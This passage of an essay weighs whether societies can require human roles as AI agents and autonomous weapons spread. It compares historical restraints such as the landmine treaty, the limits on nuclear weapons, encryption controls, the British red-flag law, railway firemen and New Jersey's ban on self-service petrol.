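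Militaries are under pressure to remove the human operator, partly because approving each shot takes time. If 20 drones approach at 100 kilometres an hour and the defenders detect them two kilometres away, the defenders have 72 seconds to respond. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve each shot can approve only seven, so the other 13 drones get through. The operator could instead approve firing at the whole group at once, but then a person no longer judges each target. Attackers have a different reason to remove the operator, because an enemy can jam the radio link that a remote pilot depends on, and a drone that picks its own target doesn't need the link.

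A ban on removing the operator would also be hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can remove the requirement with a software update. Each side would have to trust the other not to do so during a war.

The hundred or so countries that want binding rules could write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it kills whoever steps on it without anyone deciding to kill them. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided they could no longer do without mines, and all five had left the treaty by early 2026.

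### Can a society refuse a technology?

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think history shows that efforts to keep a human role required usually fail. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put up. In their view, technologies appear soon after they become possible, no matter who invents them. In 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted nearly identical telephone designs to the patent office within hours of each other.

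They explain the apparent exceptions in two ways. Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and oil did much the same job at a similar price. Countries could do without human cloning because it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. They argue that restraint failed when a technology offered quick benefits that nothing else could provide. Countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, and the American government abandoned its 1990s attempt to restrict strong encryption.

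Their account of nuclear power leaves out much of the reason for its decline. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Many of these cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Reactors still produce almost a fifth of the country's electricity, so nuclear power is only partly an example of a society refusing a technology.

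The encryption example is stronger, though Mechanize exaggerates when it says the government prosecuted developers. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for three years but was never charged. The government had largely given up export controls on encryption by 2000, because anyone could copy the software and because banks and online shops needed it. Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, another of Mechanize's examples, also failed. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes how smugglers took machines abroad and skilled workers took the designs in their heads.

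Nuclear weapons are much weaker evidence for Mechanize's argument. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Many others, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, could have built them. In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) gives much of the credit to the United States, which used alliances, pressure and sometimes threats to keep other countries from building the bomb. Although efforts to stop its invention failed, efforts to limit its spread did fairly well, even though few technologies offer a greater military advantage.

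### Wheels, solar panels and an argument that can't lose

Drago replies that societies often leave useful inventions unused. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that porters could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. Drago concludes that either civilisations choose which technologies to pursue or the best one doesn't always win.

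Historians offer some support for both sides. Richard Bulliet's *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) shows that much of the Middle East had carts in Roman times and later gave them up because camels carried goods more cheaply. People there did choose against the wheel, but for the kind of reason Mechanize would expect. The wheelbarrow fits Drago's argument better. Chinese labourers used it by about the second century, while Europeans, who had plenty of carts, seem not to have adopted it until about a thousand years later.

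The Aztecs, however, had no competitors who used wheels, whereas firms that keep people in the work have rivals that use AI agents. The Aztec example is therefore weak evidence of whether a society can go without a technology that its competitors use.

Drago's other main example, renewable energy, shows that governments can change which technology becomes cheap. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) traces solar's falling cost through American research, Japanese and German subsidies and Chinese factories. Drago says that renewables now provide close to half of electricity production. That is roughly their share of the world's generating capacity, but they generate only about a third of its electricity. Solar power took over because it became cheaper than coal, so subsidies for assistive tools would work in the same way only if these tools eventually beat agents on cost or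 quality.

Drago also accuses Mechanize of making a claim that no evidence could refute, because Mechanize can take a technology's adoption as proof that it offered a decisive advantage and explain any rejection by saying the advantage was too small or too slow. The charge is fair if nobody measures the advantage separately from adoption, but this can be done, for instance by comparing two firms' costs before knowing which will survive. Mechanize would then be wrong if agents proved much cheaper and better in some industry and every country still kept them out for decades.

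In Mechanize's thesis, Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can't entirely forgo a transformative technology, but they also accept that it may be possible to delay or regulate its use. A law requiring a doctor's signature is consistent with this, because it still allows medical AI. *human agency at stake*, an online reply to Mechanize, agrees that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit to use it. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is more sympathetic to determinism and holds that how a society produces things largely predicts what it is like. If that is right, laws that require human workers may not last long once those workers are no longer needed.

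Of Mechanize's cases, encryption is the most like AI agents, because both are software that people can easily copy and use in private. But a hospital or a bank can't hide its use of an agent as easily as a programmer can. Nuclear power is a good comparison only where an AI assistant does the job nearly as well as an agent, because society then gives up little by requiring the assistant. Cloning is a poor comparison because agents bring benefits within months, much sooner than cloning would.

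### The flag, the fireman and the petrol pump

The closest precedents are laws and contracts that required people to attend machines that might have run with fewer or none. In 1865 Britain required every self-propelled vehicle on the road to have a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the rule in 1878 and exempted light motor vehicles in 1896. The rule lasted while such vehicles were mostly heavy steam engines and people could travel by horse or train, but only a few years after practical cars appeared.

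Unions kept firemen on American railways for a generation after their work had gone, until competition from trucks made the requirement too expensive. Firemen shovelled coal on steam engines. Diesel engines have no coal fire, but in 1937 the unions won an agreement that kept firemen on most of them. By the 1950s railways were losing freight to trucks and said they could not afford the extra wages. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963 to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways phase out about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines.

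New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The ban adds perhaps a few cents a gallon. Stations compete mainly with others that have to obey the same law, and violations are easy to see. Oregon had a similar law for more than 70 years before allowing self-service throughout the state in 2023, and even then stations had to keep attendants at some of their pumps.

The petrol law preserves a job in which the attendant makes no important decisions. Rules of this kind work best when they require a person to be present, because an inspector can see whether someone is there. Checking what that person actually does takes a lawsuit, like the one in which the Amsterdam judges examined the work of Uber's reviewers.

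### When restraint lasts

Restraint has tended to last when few actors have to cooperate, others can see violations, a tolerable substitute exists, and those who abstain lose little. A rough comparison of the cases looks like this:

| Restraint | Few actors | Visible violations | Tolerable substitute | Small loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's petrol attendants | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force since 1949 |
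| Ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Has largely held since 1995 |
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | For allies of nuclear powers | No | Nine countries have them |
| Landmine treaty | No | Partly | Yes, in peacetime | Not near Russia | Five members left |
| Firemen on diesel engines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, once trucks competed | Mostly ended after 1963 |
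| American controls on encryption | No | No | No | No | Collapsed by 2000 |

No single condition decides the result. New Jersey has thousands of petrol pumps and still enforces its ban on self-service, because obeying it costs little. Limits on nuclear weapons have survived despite the advantage these weapons bring, because making them requires large, conspicuous facilities and because some countries can rely on an ally's weapons instead. The blinding-laser ban belongs to the same convention as the Geneva talks, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. The convention's consensus rule therefore doesn't prevent agreement on a weapon that armies can easily do without.

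Courts meet these conditions well. A state decides who may be a judge, hearings are mostly public, and a country whose judges are slower than software does not lose its cases to another country. Docks also meet them well until cargo can go elsewhere cheaply. Therapy meets them less well because conversations are private. Autonomous weapons meet them least well. They have fairly few major producers, but violations are hard to detect and a slower army may lose the war.

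For ordinary work, whether a government can keep a human role required largely depends on where the customers are. A government can require a human assessor for every insurance claim within its borders, and foreign insurers that sell there will have to comply too. If it required software to be written by people, its exporters would bear the whole extra cost, because it can't make customers in other countries pay more.
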